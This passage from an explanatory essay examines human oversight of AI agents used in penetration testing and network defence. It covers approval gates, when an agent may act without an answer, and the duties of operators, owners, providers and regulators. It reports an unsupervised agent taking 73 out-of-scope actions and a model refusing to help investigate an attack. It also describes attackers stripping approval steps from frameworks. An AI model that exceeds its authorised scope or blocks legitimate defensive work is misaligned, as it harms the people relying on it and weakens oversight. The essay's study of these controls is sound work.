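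The case for human oversight based on AI's technical limits is getting weaker, but somebody still has to decide what an agent may break into, however capable it is. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 85% would keep a person involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Of these, 65.5% gave control of risks and boundaries as a reason. Many respondents earn their living from penetration testing, so they may not be neutral.

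The experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that supervision reduces overreach without preventing it, though it included only one unsupervised run. In that run, the agent took 73 out-of-scope actions. The median for testers supervising the same agent was 5.5, but four of the 20 exceeded the agent's total. The unsupervised agent reported 22 valid findings but never got past the outer part of the network. Of the testers, 13 of the 20 who used the agent got past it, compared with 3 of the 20 who worked without AI.

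Happe and colleagues want people to oversee any agent working outside a sealed test environment, because an agent's choices are hard to predict or explain, its effects are open-ended, and people without a tester's training can now use one. They also warn that if agents take over the basic scans and log reviews on which beginners learn, there will eventually be fewer experts able to tell when an agent is wrong. They want governments to create other routes into the profession and to treat overseeing AI as a separate skill.

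### The cost of waiting

Approving every action takes time that a defender may not have. Some intrusions with ARTEX went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Suppose Pellworth uses an agent to fight off such an attack, and the agent needs to take 200 actions. If the administrator spends a minute approving each one, the approvals alone take 3 hours and 20 minutes. By then the attacker, who doesn't wait for approval, would already have privileged access.

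The usual reply is to require approval only where a mistake would be permanent or would affect somebody else. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. Under such a rule, Pellworth's agent could lock a suspicious account immediately but would need approval to wipe a server. If four of its 200 actions need approval and each approval takes five minutes, the administrator spends 20 minutes on them, and the agent can carry out the other 196 in the meantime.

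This answers most of the objection, but somebody has to list the actions the gate covers. If the agent decides which actions are irreversible, the gate depends on the judgement it is supposed to check. Some actions are also easy to reverse on a computer but can still cause lasting harm elsewhere. The administrator can unlock the drivers' accounts in a minute, but by then the milk may have missed its delivery. Pellworth should therefore draw up the list in advance, with people who know the business, and have software enforce it.

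Meaningful oversight also requires a rule for what an agent does when nobody answers its request for approval. A defending agent that detects an intrusion at 2:10 a.m. should probably isolate the backup server without permission, because an hour's isolation does little damage, while an hour's delay could mean losing the payroll records. A testing agent that gets no answer should stop, because it isn't competing with an attacker and the worst result of waiting until morning is a longer test. The objection that human approval is too slow is therefore much weaker for testing than for defence, although many of the same tools are used for both.

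Providers' safeguards can slow defenders too. Happe and colleagues report that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, its preferred model, Anthropic's Opus, refused to help with the analysis, so the company switched to an open-weight model. Access programmes are one remedy, but organisations need approval before an attack because they can't wait several days for an answer during one.

### When the operator is the attacker

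All of these measures depend on an operator who wants to avoid harm. Happe and colleagues call human approval "a safety measure, not a security one", because a criminal can approve the attack. GTG-1002's reviews of 2 to 20 minutes served only the attackers, and expert plans and planted errors would likewise help only the attackers if such a group used them. A criminal can also remove the approval step from a downloaded framework.

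The duties of the four possible overseers therefore differ a good deal between an authorised test and a crime.

| Overseer | In an authorised test | In an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Enforces the scope, staffs the gates, keeps the record and stops the agent | Nothing that anyone can rely on |
| System owner | Sets the scope, keeps its own logs and runs the checks | Limits what a stolen login can reach and contains intruders automatically |
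| Model provider | Verifies the tester and offers gates that software enforces | Detects misuse, closes accounts and warns victims |
| Public authority | Requires proof of oversight from regulated firms | Warns, investigates and prosecutes |

Network owners bear most of the responsibility for oversight during an attack, because only they are certain to be connected to the network. They cannot make the attacker's agent ask permission, but they can require human approval for certain actions on their own systems. Pellworth could require a second person to approve any bulk copy of the payroll database, whoever requests it. An attacker could then get approval only by deceiving or impersonating an employee. Happe and colleagues also advise owners to remove software they don't need, so that attackers cannot exploit its flaws.

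Providers may recognise an attack too late to stop it, but they can still tell victims what they saw. If attackers can run a model on their own computers, the provider's last chance to intervene is when it decides whether to release the model. Happe and colleagues generally favour open models, but recommend that developers keep models with offensive capabilities closed and check who uses them.

Authorities can impose oversight on banks, power companies and the firms that test them, though not on criminals. Happe and colleagues suggest using existing laws, namely NIS2 and DORA in the European Union and CIRCIA in the United States. DORA seems the best fit because it already requires some financial firms to commission penetration tests. CIRCIA mainly covers incident reporting, so a duty to supervise agents would probably need new legislation. Under any of these laws, a firm could easily claim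 to have a human in the loop. Regulators would learn more by asking how long it took to stop its agents in the last drill and how many requests planted to test its reviewers were approved.
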